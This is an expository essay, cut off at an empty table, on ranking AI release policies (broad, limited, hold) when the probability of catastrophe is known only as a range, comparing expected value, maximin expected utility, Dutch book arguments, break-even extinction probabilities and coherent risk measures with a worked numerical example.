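# Ranking risky AI deployment policies when the probability of catastrophe is imprecise

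## Choosing a policy when only a range of probabilities is known

Decision theory studies how to choose between actions when their results depend on facts the chooser does not know. Its standard method is to take the action with the highest expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. This requires a single probability for each outcome, but sometimes the evidence supports only a range. AI developers and regulators are often in that position when they decide whether to release a system that might contribute to a catastrophe. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases: use one probability anyway, judge each option by the least favourable probability, apply a chosen degree of pessimism, minimise regret, leave some options unranked, or order the options by an index of riskiness.

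A developer with a finished system can release it broadly, release it to a limited group, or hold it back. Each option is a policy, and developers combine them. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose both a broad and a limited release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology that pass many questions on those subjects to other models. Mythos is available to organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research and apply for access. On its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic acknowledges that making such a capable model generally available "comes with risks", including wide-reaching cyberattacks and dangerous bioweapons.

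A developer can change its deployment policy within months. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic at first thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for an earlier model of this class and gave access to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, it released a public version with new safeguards.

The textbook way to make that choice requires a probability of catastrophe, and so do safety standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide on safety in standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. But *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on how one defines the event. The chance that one conversation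 causes harm may be tiny, while the chance that some conversation causes harm during the year is much larger, because it accumulates over users and time. If each conversation carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of harm, a million conversations would bring the chance of at least one harm to about 63%.

Careful wording solves that problem, but not the problem of measurement that the paper also raises. The paper lists the use of an AI system to create a bioweapon among the events whose probability is especially hard to quantify. There is no long record of comparable releases in which to count such events.

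### Risk and ambiguity

Economists speak of risk when the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known, as with a fair die, and of ambiguity when the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, point out that when the economist Frank Knight separated "risk" from "uncertainty" in 1921, he was asking whether a probability had an objective basis, although writers often credit him with the distinction between known and unknown probabilities. Knight thought people without an objective basis would still form an estimate and act on it. By contrast, John Maynard Keynes held, also in 1921, that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of them cannot even be compared.

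The term "ambiguity" comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist better known for leaking the Pentagon Papers, and so does the standard illustration. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion nobody reveals. Someone will draw one ball, and a person has to choose between two bets, each with a prize of $100:

- one pays if the ball is red;
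- the other pays if it is black.

Then comes a second choice, from the same urn and for the same prize:

- one bet pays if the ball is red or yellow;
- the other pays if it is black or yellow.

People typically bet on red in the first choice and black-or-yellow in the second, preferring the bet with known odds both times. Red wins with a probability of exactly 1/3, while black wins with a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Black-or-yellow wins with a probability of exactly 2/3, while red-or-yellow wins with a probability anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

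But no assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers red to black because red is likelier to win must think P(red) > P(black). Someone who prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow must think P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). P(yellow) cancels, which leaves P(black) > P(red). Leonard Savage's theory, which dominated the field at the time, required a rational person to act as if guided by one set of probabilities. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, replied that many reasonable people neither act that way nor wish to, yet their behaviour is "deliberate and orderly".

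Researchers disagree about how much the urn example proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments in which the pattern appeared less often than textbooks suggest. It also reports a suggestion by the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that people may treat the bet like one offered by a stranger, who probably knows something they don't. Ordinary probability theory can account for that kind of suspicion.

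Another peculiarity of the urn matters more for AI. Nothing distinguishes black from yellow, so symmetry suggests a probability of 1/3 for each. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, call the elegance of Ellsberg's experiments misleading because most real problems have no such symmetry. They give the example of John and Lisa, who are both 70, smoke, and have identical cholesterol and blood pressure readings. In May 2010, five online calculators put John's chance of heart disease over the next ten years at 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% and 50%. Lisa's estimates ranged from 11% to 27%. The highest estimate for John was about double the lowest, even though heart disease is common and doctors have vast records of it. For an AI catastrophe, we have neither comparable records nor a symmetry from which to assign probabilities.

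### The probability set

One response is to consider every probability distribution that the evidence does not rule out, rather than choose a single one. These distributions form the probability set, also called a credal set or a set of priors. For Ellsberg's urn, the set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3, black a probability λ between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − λ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion and the whole committee represents what a single person believes.

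The smallest probability that any member gives to an event is its lower probability, and the largest is its upper probability. Black has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. The lower probability of an event and the upper probability of its opposite always add up to 1, so "not black" has an upper probability of 1 and a lower probability of 1/3.

A set of probabilities like this can describe someone who has a definite opinion but has trouble putting a number on it, or someone who has thought the matter through and concluded that the evidence doesn't support a single number. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, had the second person in mind when he wrote that on some evidence a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The second case causes trouble for a developer because introspection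 can't supply the missing number.

Once there is a set of probabilities, there is also a set of expected values. For a single distribution p, the expected value of an action f is the sum, over all the ways the world might be, of the probability of each multiplied by what f is worth there:

E_p(f) = Σ p(ω) · f(ω)

Each committee member does this sum with its own p. A $100 bet on red is worth $33.33 to every member, but a $100 bet on black is worth anywhere from $0 to $66.67, depending on the member's p. When the probabilities fill a range, as they do for the urn, the expected values fill an interval, and overlapping intervals have no obvious order.

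### An example with three policies

The rules for ranking policies are easiest to compare on one set of numbers. Suppose a developer has built a system that may be dangerous, meaning that it would cause a catastrophe if released widely. Let θ (theta) be the probability that it is dangerous. The evidence shows only that θ is between 0.001 and 0.25. These bounds correspond to the median forecasts for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 that sceptical and worried participants gave at the start of a study described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Those forecasts were about AI in general, but this example applies them to a single imaginary system.

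The values are in units of welfare, and they are invented.

- **Broad release** is worth 10 if there is no catastrophe and −100 if there is one.
- **Limited release** is worth 6 if there is no catastrophe and −100 if there is one. Fewer people have access, so a dangerous system causes a catastrophe only half the time, and the probability of catastrophe is θ/2.
- **Holding** the system back is worth 0 whatever the truth about the system.

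The expected value of Broad is 10 × (1 − θ) − 100 × θ, which simplifies to 10 − 110θ. The expected value of Limited is 6 × (1 − θ/2) − 100 × θ/2, which simplifies to 6 − 53θ. Both formulas are linear in θ, so each policy's highest and lowest expected values are at the ends of the range of θ.

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe | Expected value | At θ = 0.001 | At θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
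| Broad | 0.001 to 0.25 | 10 − 110θ | 9.89 | −17.5 |
| Limited | 0.0005 to 0.125 | 6 − 53θ | 5.947 | −7.25 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intervals in the last two columns, −17.5 to 9.89 for Broad and −7.25 to 5.947 for Limited, do not show that both policies depend on the same θ. Because they do, Broad cannot come out at its worst while Limited comes out at its best. Subtracting Limited's formula from Broad's gives Broad's advantage as 4 − 57θ, which ranges from −10.25 to 3.943. Treating the two intervals as if they could vary separately would widen that range to between −23.447 and 17.14. This matters because some of the proposed rules use only each policy's own interval, while others compare policies one θ at a time.

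The example also leaves out other developers, which no real developer could ignore. It scores holding at 0, as if nothing else would change while the system went undeployed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a treaty under which nations would halt work towards superintelligence. It notes that if halting turns out to be a mistake, a nation forgoes economic, scientific and medical benefits and may fall behind nations that carry on. The example captures the forgone benefits as the gap between 0 and 10, but it does not capture falling behind or a catastrophe that somebody else causes.

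The second omission does not change the ranking of the three policies in at least one case. Suppose other developers will cause a catastrophe with some fixed probability, independently of anything this developer does, and that its value is again −100. Each policy's expected value is then scaled down by the same factor and lowered by the same amount, so their order at any given θ stays the same. The order can change if the developer's choice affects the others, for instance if holding back lets a more careless developer take the market, or if a broad release starts a race.

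Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, stress that decision theory requires the chooser to specify the possible states of the world in advance, so it covers only "known unknowns". A wide range for θ expresses doubt about how likely a catastrophe is, but it does not account for harms that nobody has thought of.

People also disagree about values, although the example uses the same scale for everyone. Two regulators might agree on every probability and still disagree about which policy to choose because one values a catastrophe at −100 and the other at −1,000. Broad's expected value stays positive until θ reaches about 0.09 with the first figure, but only until about 0.01 with the second.

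### No policy is best throughout the range

Dominitz and Manski recommend eliminating dominated actions before applying any contested rule, a step that almost nobody disputes. An action is dominated if some alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Here there are two states. If the system is safe, Broad is worth 10, Limited 6 and Hold 0. If it is dangerous, Hold is worth 0, Limited averages −47 (halfway between 6 and −100) and Broad is worth −100. The ranking in the second state is the reverse of the first, so no policy is dominated.

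This is the usual situation. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

Which policy has the highest expected value depends on θ, and the switching points follow from the formulas. Broad beats Limited when 10 − 110θ is greater than 6 − 53θ, that is, when θ is below 4/57, or about 0.070. Limited beats Hold when 6 − 53θ is above zero, which means θ below 6/53, or about 0.113. A few values between the extremes show the changeover:

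| θ | Broad | Limited | Hold | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 3.35 | 0 | Broad |
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 1.23 | 0 | Limited |
| 0.20 | −12 | −4.6 | 0 | Hold |

If the evidence confined θ to any one of these regions, the developer would not need a more precise estimate, because every remaining probability would favour the same policy. For example, the upper end of a range from 0.02 to 0.06 is three times the lower end, but Broad ranks first throughout. The range from 0.001 to 0.25, however, spans all three regions.

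Asking which policy is best over the largest part of the range doesn't help either, because the answer depends on the scale. On a linear scale, Hold is best over more than half the range. But forecasters often think about small probabilities on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as the step from 0.01 to 0.1. On that scale, Broad is best over more than three quarters of the range. The evidence gives no reason to prefer either scale, so choosing a policy requires a further principle about how to act on a set of probabilities.

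## The view that one probability should be used

The standard advice in economics is to pick a single probability, however rough, and choose the policy with the highest expected value. Its defenders accept that the evidence on a new AI system may be limited, but they argue that someone who refuses to act on a single probability will either choose inconsistently or use one without admitting it.

### Savage's axioms

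The argument rests on a theorem Savage published in 1954. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already derived utility, a numerical scale of how good outcomes are, from a rational person's preferences, but they took the probabilities as given. Savage derived both utility and probability from preferences alone.

He used seven axioms, or rules for consistent preference. Four of them do most of the work:

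- A person can rank any two actions, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- If two actions have the same result in some state of the world, that shared result makes no difference to which one the person prefers. This is the sure-thing principle.
- Someone who would rather bet on one event than on another doesn't switch when the prize changes.
- A person can divide the world into events so improbable that changing an action's result in just one of them never reverses a preference.

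The third rule ranks events by how likely the person thinks they are, and the fourth makes the ranking fine enough to determine a single probability for each event. Anyone who obeys all seven rules chooses as if they were maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution.

People who make the typical choices in Ellsberg's urn break the sure-thing principle. Collins, in *Subjective expected utility theory*, explains informally that someone who would prefer A to B if a state held, and would also prefer A if it didn't, should prefer A without knowing which is true. Suppose the person could first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the two bets in each pair pay the same, and if it isn't, each pair is a choice between red and black. So a person who bets on red in the first pair should bet on red-or-yellow in the second, but most people bet on black-or-yellow.

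Savage and Ellsberg disagreed about whether that counts against the people or against the axiom. Even if Savage was right, his theorem doesn't determine which probability to use. Two developers could both obey every axiom while one sets θ at 0.001 and the other sets it at 0.25.

### Bets that nobody can decline

The economist Milton Friedman, who had worked with Savage, rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. SUERF's *Radical uncertainty*, a critical account of this history, quotes his claim that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives the example of New Yorkers who say that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but still go to work. They would surely refuse to go if they thought the probability was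 more than negligible.

But a choice like the commuter's shows only that they put the probability below some level, not what exact probability they assign. In the running example, a developer who picks Limited acts as if θ were between 0.070 and 0.113, and one who picks Hold acts as if it were above 0.113. No probability is consistent with the choices people typically make in Ellsberg's urn problem.

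The Dutch book argument is meant to show that people who break the rules of probability will lose money. It goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone who has a degree of belief of 0.51 in both a statement and its negation. They would pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one bet will pay, so they would spend $1.02 to receive $1.

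A bookmaker can guarantee a loss for someone whose probabilities add up wrongly, but a person with a range of probabilities can decline both sides of a bet. If their range for θ runs from 0.001 to 0.25, they might pay up to a tenth of a cent for a bet that returns $1 if the system is dangerous, and sell the same bet for 25 cents or more. At 10 cents they would neither buy nor sell. Every bet they accept has an expected gain of at least zero under every distribution in their set, so any bundle of those bets does too. A bundle that was certain to lose would have a negative expected gain, so no bookmaker can guarantee them a loss.

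People who assign ranges of probabilities to events would seldom bet. Bewley points out in *Knightian decision theory* that two such people who disagree about an event will not bet with each other unless one's lowest probability for it is above the other's highest.

Phillips-Robins accepts that people naturally decline strange bets, but he denies that policymakers can. Just as a pedestrian at a crossing must either cross or stay put, a regulator that does nothing about a risky technology has still chosen a policy, and that policy can do harm if it turns out to be wrong. He therefore calls deep uncertainty, where nobody can give numerical probabilities, "an incoherent concept in practical policymaking". He is writing about Circular A-4, the guidance on how US agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of regulations, and he wants agencies to quantify catastrophic risks as well.

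As Phillips-Robins says, a developer has to choose among Broad, Limited and Hold, but it doesn't need a single probability to do so. It could pick Hold by looking only at the worst case. He adds that if policymakers choose wrongly, reality will make a book against them. That stretches the term, because a Dutch book is a loss that is certain in advance, and even a regulator with an excellent probability estimate can lose through bad luck.

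Ellsberg's urn provides a better argument for his side. Suppose someone holds two bets on the same draw, one on black and one on red-or-yellow. Together they pay $100 whatever the colour. A person with the typical preferences would pay, say, $1 to swap black for red and another $1 to swap red-or-yellow for black-or-yellow. The new pair also pays $100 whatever the colour, so the person has spent $2 without changing the payout.

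They could avoid the loss by considering the two swaps together. The Dutch book argument assumes that this makes no difference. One of its premises, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle, is that a person should pay for a bundle of bets the sum of what they would pay for each bet separately. Someone who dislikes ambiguity has a good reason to reject this principle, because bets that are ambiguous on their own can cancel out in a bundle. But an agency may find it hard to consider its decisions together when different offices make them years apart.

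Phillips-Robins also answers critics who doubt that these probabilities are meaningful. The philosopher Jon Elster remarked that a political scientist could be induced to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would think of acting on it. Phillips-Robins replies that every decision implicitly relies on some probability, so the way to deal with bad estimates is to improve them. He similarly argues that people who want precaution only against threats above some threshold of plausibility need probabilities to set that threshold.

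But he doesn't trust the numbers completely. When a result depends on a tiny, uncertain probability of an enormous loss, he wants agencies to also give a convincing argument in words.

### Break-even probabilities for AI

Economists have applied expected utility to the question of whether to develop advanced AI at all. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a constant yearly risk of human extinction. Society chooses how many years, T, to use it. With growth g and yearly risk δ, consumption grows from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance of survival falls to e^(−δT). The best T maximises

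e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where u is the utility of consumption and extinction counts as zero. Using the AI for a little longer is worthwhile as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below g/δ. Jones puts that value at about 6 for the United States today, from $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 of yearly consumption. As people get richer the value rises, and eventually more growth isn't worth the risk.

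The model's result depends heavily on the probability δ. If δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10, and with logarithmic utility society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, but the chance of extinction would be one in three. If δ is 2%, then g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should stop at once. Jones says both values of δ are "completely made up".

The curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses value, matters just as much. When δ is 1%, raising the curvature from 1 (logarithmic utility) to 2 reduces the best T from 40 years to 4.5, with a total risk of 4%.

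Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble and calculates the probability of extinction at which society would be indifferent between taking the gamble and refusing it. If growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, this break-even probability is 35% when utility is almost logarithmic, 4.9% at a curvature of 2 and 1.9% at a curvature of 3. If AI also halves the death rate, the last two figures rise to 29% and 26.5%. Above a curvature of 1, utility is bounded however much consumption grows, but longer lives raise welfare in the same way that extinction lowers it.

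*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) makes a similar calculation for AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. If W₀ is welfare without such AI and W₁ is welfare with a version that stays safe, a planner should accept an immediate extinction probability p as long as (1 − p) × W₁ is greater than W₀. The break-even p is therefore 1 − W₀/W₁. The table gives some of the paper's results. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which the planner marks down future welfare, and growth without the AI is 1.75%.

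| Curvature of utility | 5% growth, 3% discount rate | 30% growth, 3% discount rate | 30% growth, 1% discount rate | 30% growth, 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | Anything below 100% | Anything below 100% | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 45% | 69% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.00055% | 0.00115% | 0.00071% | 0.00127% |

Faster growth always raises the acceptable risk, but much less than lower curvature does. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner, with a lower discount rate, would accept more risk. This holds in their results at a curvature of 1, but at 1.5 and 2 a more patient planner mostly accepts less. At those higher curvatures, ordinary growth would also get close to the ceiling eventually, so a patient planner gains little from reaching it sooner and would lose a long future in a catastrophe.

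At a curvature of 2, Jones's break-even probability is thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's, mainly because they set the zero of utility differently. Jones chooses it so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner put it at a subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. This puts people so close to the upper limit of utility that even enormous growth adds almost nothing. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, with a curvature of 1.5, their zero also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. That is hard to reconcile with how people trade money against safety, so 0.28% looks too low.

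A break-even probability removes the need for a precise estimate when it falls outside the planner's range. In Growiec and Prettner's results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, a curvature of 1 gives a break-even probability of 45%, which is above the running example's range of 0.1% to 25%, and a curvature of 2 gives one below it. But 0.28% falls inside the range, as do Jones's 1.9% and 4.9%, and in those cases the planner still has to decide which probability in the range to use.

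One way to arrive at a single probability is to weight the possible ones. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats every extinction risk from 0% to 2% over roughly the next decade as equally likely. He also varies how well safety spending works and how much a life is worth, and calculates the best level of spending for 10 million combinations. The average is 8.1% of GDP a year, although in a third of cases the best level is zero. When he extends the range to 10%, the average rises to 20.7%. But a government has to pick one level before it knows which combination is true, and the best single level may differ from the average of the best levels for each combination.

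Jones maximises expected utility in both papers. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari asked whether the papers should allow for aversion to ambiguity instead.

### Which single probability?

In the running example, a developer who wants one value of θ might take the midpoint of 0.001 and 0.25, which is 0.1255. Another might take the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two numbers, which is 0.0158. People often use the geometric mean for quantities that range over several orders of magnitude. Given these values, the first developer should hold the system back and the second should release it broadly.

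| Single value used | θ | Broad | Limited | Hold | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic midpoint | 0.1255 | −3.81 | −0.65 | 0 | Hold |
| Geometric mean | 0.0158 | 8.26 | 5.16 | 0 | Broad |

They have the same evidence, values and rule for choosing, and differ only in how they average. The arithmetic midpoint of two very unequal numbers is about half the larger one, so lowering the low end from 0.001 to 0.00001 still leaves the midpoint at about 0.125. The same change would reduce the geometric mean to a tenth of its former value. If the low end were zero, the geometric mean would be zero too, so one completely confident sceptic could overrule everybody else.

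Defenders of a single probability can reply that the developer should start by choosing weights rather than a type of average. Expected value is linear in θ here, so only the weighted arithmetic mean of θ matters. Suppose the developer splits the weight between the two ends of the range. Broad is best if 0.25 gets less than about 28% of the weight, Limited is best between 28% and 45%, and Hold is best above that. The midpoint gives each end half the weight. The geometric mean amounts to giving 0.25 a weight of only 6%, which few people would choose if it were stated that way.

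Stating the weights has the advantage of giving people something definite to argue about. But evidence too thin to single out one probability is also too thin to determine the weights. If they are spread evenly, the answer again depends on the scale. Even weights on θ give it a mean of 0.1255 and favour Hold, while even weights on its logarithm give θ a mean of 0.045 and favour Broad.

Another defence is to choose a pooling rule, a formula for merging several probability distributions into one, by its mathematical properties. This at least rules out the plain geometric mean, which gives 0.016 for "dangerous" and 0.866 for "safe", a total of only 0.88. A developer who priced bets that way would sell a guaranteed dollar for 88 cents, and so accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Scaling the two numbers up to add to 1 avoids this and gives a θ of 0.018, which still favours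 Broad.

The corrected geometric rule is attractive because the developer gets the same answer whether it merges the probabilities before or after updating them on a test result. Arithmetic averaging with fixed equal weights doesn't have this property. If the test result is twice as likely when the system is dangerous as when it is safe, averaging gives 0.223 when the developer merges first and 0.201 when it updates first.

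But the arithmetic rule's answer, unlike the geometric rule's, doesn't depend on how finely the developer divides up the possibilities. Suppose the developer splits "dangerous" into biological and cyber dangers. The low estimate of 0.001 divides equally between them, and the high estimate of 0.25 divides into 0.24 for biological and 0.01 for cyber. The arithmetic average for the two dangers together is still 0.1255, but the geometric rule's answer drops from 0.018 to 0.015, even though both estimates of the overall danger are unchanged.

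If the two ends of the range come from different forecasters, their track records may help set the weights. Otherwise, a developer has to decide which property to give up, and in this example that decision determines whether it chooses Broad or Hold.

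## The view that the worst probability should decide

A developer that can't justify any particular weights on the probabilities in its range can instead judge each policy by the probability least favourable to it. Under this rule, called maximin expected value, the developer calculates each policy's expected value under every distribution in the probability set and chooses the policy whose lowest expected value is highest. In the running example, both forms of release do worst at θ = 0.25. The lowest expected value is −17.5 for Broad, −7.25 for Limited and 0 for Hold, so the developer should hold the system back.

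The rule comes from statistics. In a 1950 book, the statistician Abraham Wald recommended that someone who doesn't know which distribution produced their data choose the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. Because a loss is a negative value, this is the same as choosing the procedure whose lowest expected value is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote Wald's view that the rule is generally "a reasonable solution" when a prior distribution doesn't exist or is unknown. They distinguish it from Savage's suggestion to minimise the largest regret.

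### The axioms behind the rule

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave Wald's rule a basis in axioms, as Savage had done for expected utility. They proved that a person's preferences obey certain axioms if and only if that person chooses as if by maximin expected value.

Four of the six axioms are fairly routine. A person can rank any two actions consistently, as in Savage's theory. If one action does at least as well as another in every state of the world, they like it at least as much. They are not indifferent between all actions. And no result is infinitely good or bad, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A with a small enough chance of C instead is still better than B. This last axiom matters for AI because it excludes anyone who would refuse every gamble with the slightest chance of extinction.

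The other two axioms concern mixtures. A person mixes two bets half and half by tossing a fair coin to decide which one counts. Expected utility theory requires that mixing two actions with the same third action never changes their order. In Ellsberg's urn, a $100 bet on red is worth at least $33.33 and a bet on black at least $0, so a cautious person prefers red. Mixing each bet half and half with a bet on yellow reverses this preference. The red-and-yellow mixture is worth at least $16.67, but the black-and-yellow mixture is worth exactly $33.33, because any change in the urn's contents that lowers the value of the black bet raises the value of the yellow bet by the same amount.

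Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore use a weaker axiom, certainty independence, which requires the order of two actions to stay the same after mixing only when the third action has the same result in every state. A sure $50 is such an action, so it can't offset differences between states in what a bet pays. When each bet is mixed with the $50, red is worth at least $41.67 and black at least $25, so red still comes first.

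The remaining axiom, uncertainty aversion, is a preference for hedging. Someone who is indifferent between two actions likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Black and yellow are each worth at least $0, but their half-and-half mixture is worth $33.33.

People who obey all six axioms value an action f at

V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(ω) · u(f(ω)),

where u is utility and C is a set of probability distributions. The formula follows from five of the axioms, and the sixth, which rules out indifference between all actions, serves only to make C unique. The formula also accounts for the typical choices in Ellsberg's urn, since black-or-yellow is worth $66.67 and red-or-yellow at least $33.33.

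But C describes a person's choices, and it need not contain every distribution that the evidence allows. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) points out that the size of C reflects both how little the person knows and how cautious they are. Two developers with the same evidence about θ could both obey every axiom while one holds the system back, choosing as if the range ended at 0.25, and the other releases it broadly, choosing as if the range ended at 0.05.

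### Worst outcomes and worst probabilities

An older and cruder rule, plain maximin, ranks options only by their worst outcomes and ignores probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B. That seems sensible when nobody knows the odds, but the rule would select B even if the chance of the bullet were one in ten million.

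The two rules agree in the running example, but they separate when the range is lower.

| Policy | Worst outcome | Lowest expected value, θ up to 0.25 | Lowest expected value, θ up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | −100 | −17.5 | 4.5 |
| Limited | −100 | −7.25 | 3.35 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain maximin ranks Broad and Limited as equally bad, although Limited halves the chance of catastrophe. It also selects Hold whatever the probability range, as long as a catastrophe is possible, whereas maximin expected value selects Broad once the upper end of the range is 0.05.

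This difference affects the standard objection that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects the objection when nobody can assign any probabilities, but he accepts that a version of it could succeed when the probability lies within known limits, such as 0.02% and 0.05%. Plain maximin would require precautions against a terrible outcome even then. But with θ no higher than 0.05%, Broad's lowest expected value is 9.945, and maximin expected value easily selects it.

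### Coherent risk measures

Financial mathematicians reached the same formula while trying to decide how much capital a bank should hold. A risk measure, as Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, define it, is the amount of money that someone must add to a financial position to make it acceptable. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, called a measure coherent if it has four properties:

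- A position that never does worse than another has no higher risk.
- Adding a certain sum of money lowers the risk by that sum.
- The risk of two positions together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.
- Doubling a position doubles its risk, a property that some later writers reject.

Under mild technical conditions, every coherent measure is the largest expected loss over some set Q of distributions:

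ρ(X) = max over q in Q of E_q(−X).

The largest expected loss is the lowest expected value with its sign reversed, so ranking policies from least to most risky gives the same order as maximin expected value. The resemblance already appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof, which derives the same four properties, with the signs reversed, before deriving the formula. In the running example, Broad has a risk of 17.5 because a guaranteed extra benefit of 17.5 would raise its lowest expected value to zero.

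Value at risk, the measure banks most often use, lacks the third property. Under this measure, a position is acceptable if the probability of a loss is no higher than some level, say 5%. Two AI systems that each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe would each pass alone, but the pair would fail, because the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 7.84%. Value at risk also doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond the threshold are.

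Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, avoids both problems. At the 5% level, it is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Suppose the developer knows that θ is exactly 0.02 and is considering Broad. Out of 100 cases, two are catastrophes worth −100 and the other 98 are worth 10. The worst five are the two catastrophes and three ordinary cases, which average (−200 + 30)/5 = −34. The conditional value at risk is therefore 34, even though Broad's expected value is 7.8.

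The same number is also a worst expected loss. For the 5% level, the set Q contains every distribution that gives no event more than 1/0.05 = 20 times its original probability. Such a distribution can raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.02 to 0.4, which gives Broad an expected value of 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 10 = −34. Someone who applies this measure to a known risk of 2% therefore values Broad exactly as a maximin chooser would if they thought the risk might be as high as 40%. The set comes entirely from the chosen level of caution, since the probability isn't in doubt.

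### Several distributions and a tail

A regulator may worry both about the tail of a distribution and about which distribution is right. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2021) starts with an example of two firms that measure the same portfolio with different models and report different risks. The paper defines risk measures that take two inputs, a loss and a set of candidate distributions, and examines what follows from simple requirements on both.

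Two requirements imply that a risk measure must use the worst case. Enlarging the set of distributions must never lower the measured risk, and a loss that is no riskier than another under every distribution in the set must be no riskier overall. If a guaranteed loss of 5 counts as a risk of 5, the measure must equal the highest risk found under any single distribution in the set. With further requirements, chiefly that the risk of two combined losses under a single distribution is the sum of their separate risks, it must equal the highest expected loss. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange uses a measure of this form to decide how much collateral traders must post.

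Their framework also covers the worst conditional value at risk over a set, which combines caution about the tail with caution about the probabilities. This combination is too cautious in the running example. At θ = 0.25, the worst 5% of cases are all catastrophes under Broad, and also under Limited, where a catastrophe has a probability of 0.125. Both policies therefore get a risk of 100, and the limited release shows no advantage, just as under plain maximin.

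Banks choose many of the models they use, and a bank can lower its worst-case figure by leaving distributions out. Regulators counter this by checking banks' models against past losses. An AI developer that supplied its own probability set would have the same incentive to leave distributions out, but a regulator would have no record of catastrophes to check the set against.

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes a tail-loss screen for AI systems themselves. Here a policy is the rule a system uses to select its actions. An institution simulates each candidate policy many times and discards any whose probability of breaking a constraint, or whose conditional value at risk, exceeds a set limit. It then compares the expected utilities of the remaining policies.

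In Duffey's example, two policies each run for 20 steps. Conditions start normal and have a 2% chance of turning adverse at each step, after which they stay adverse. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 per normal step and a conservative one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 per adverse step, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 when conditions turn. A run breaks the constraint if its total is −40 or lower. Duffey simulated each policy 200,000 times.

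| Policy | Expected utility | Chance of breaking the constraint | Average loss in worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
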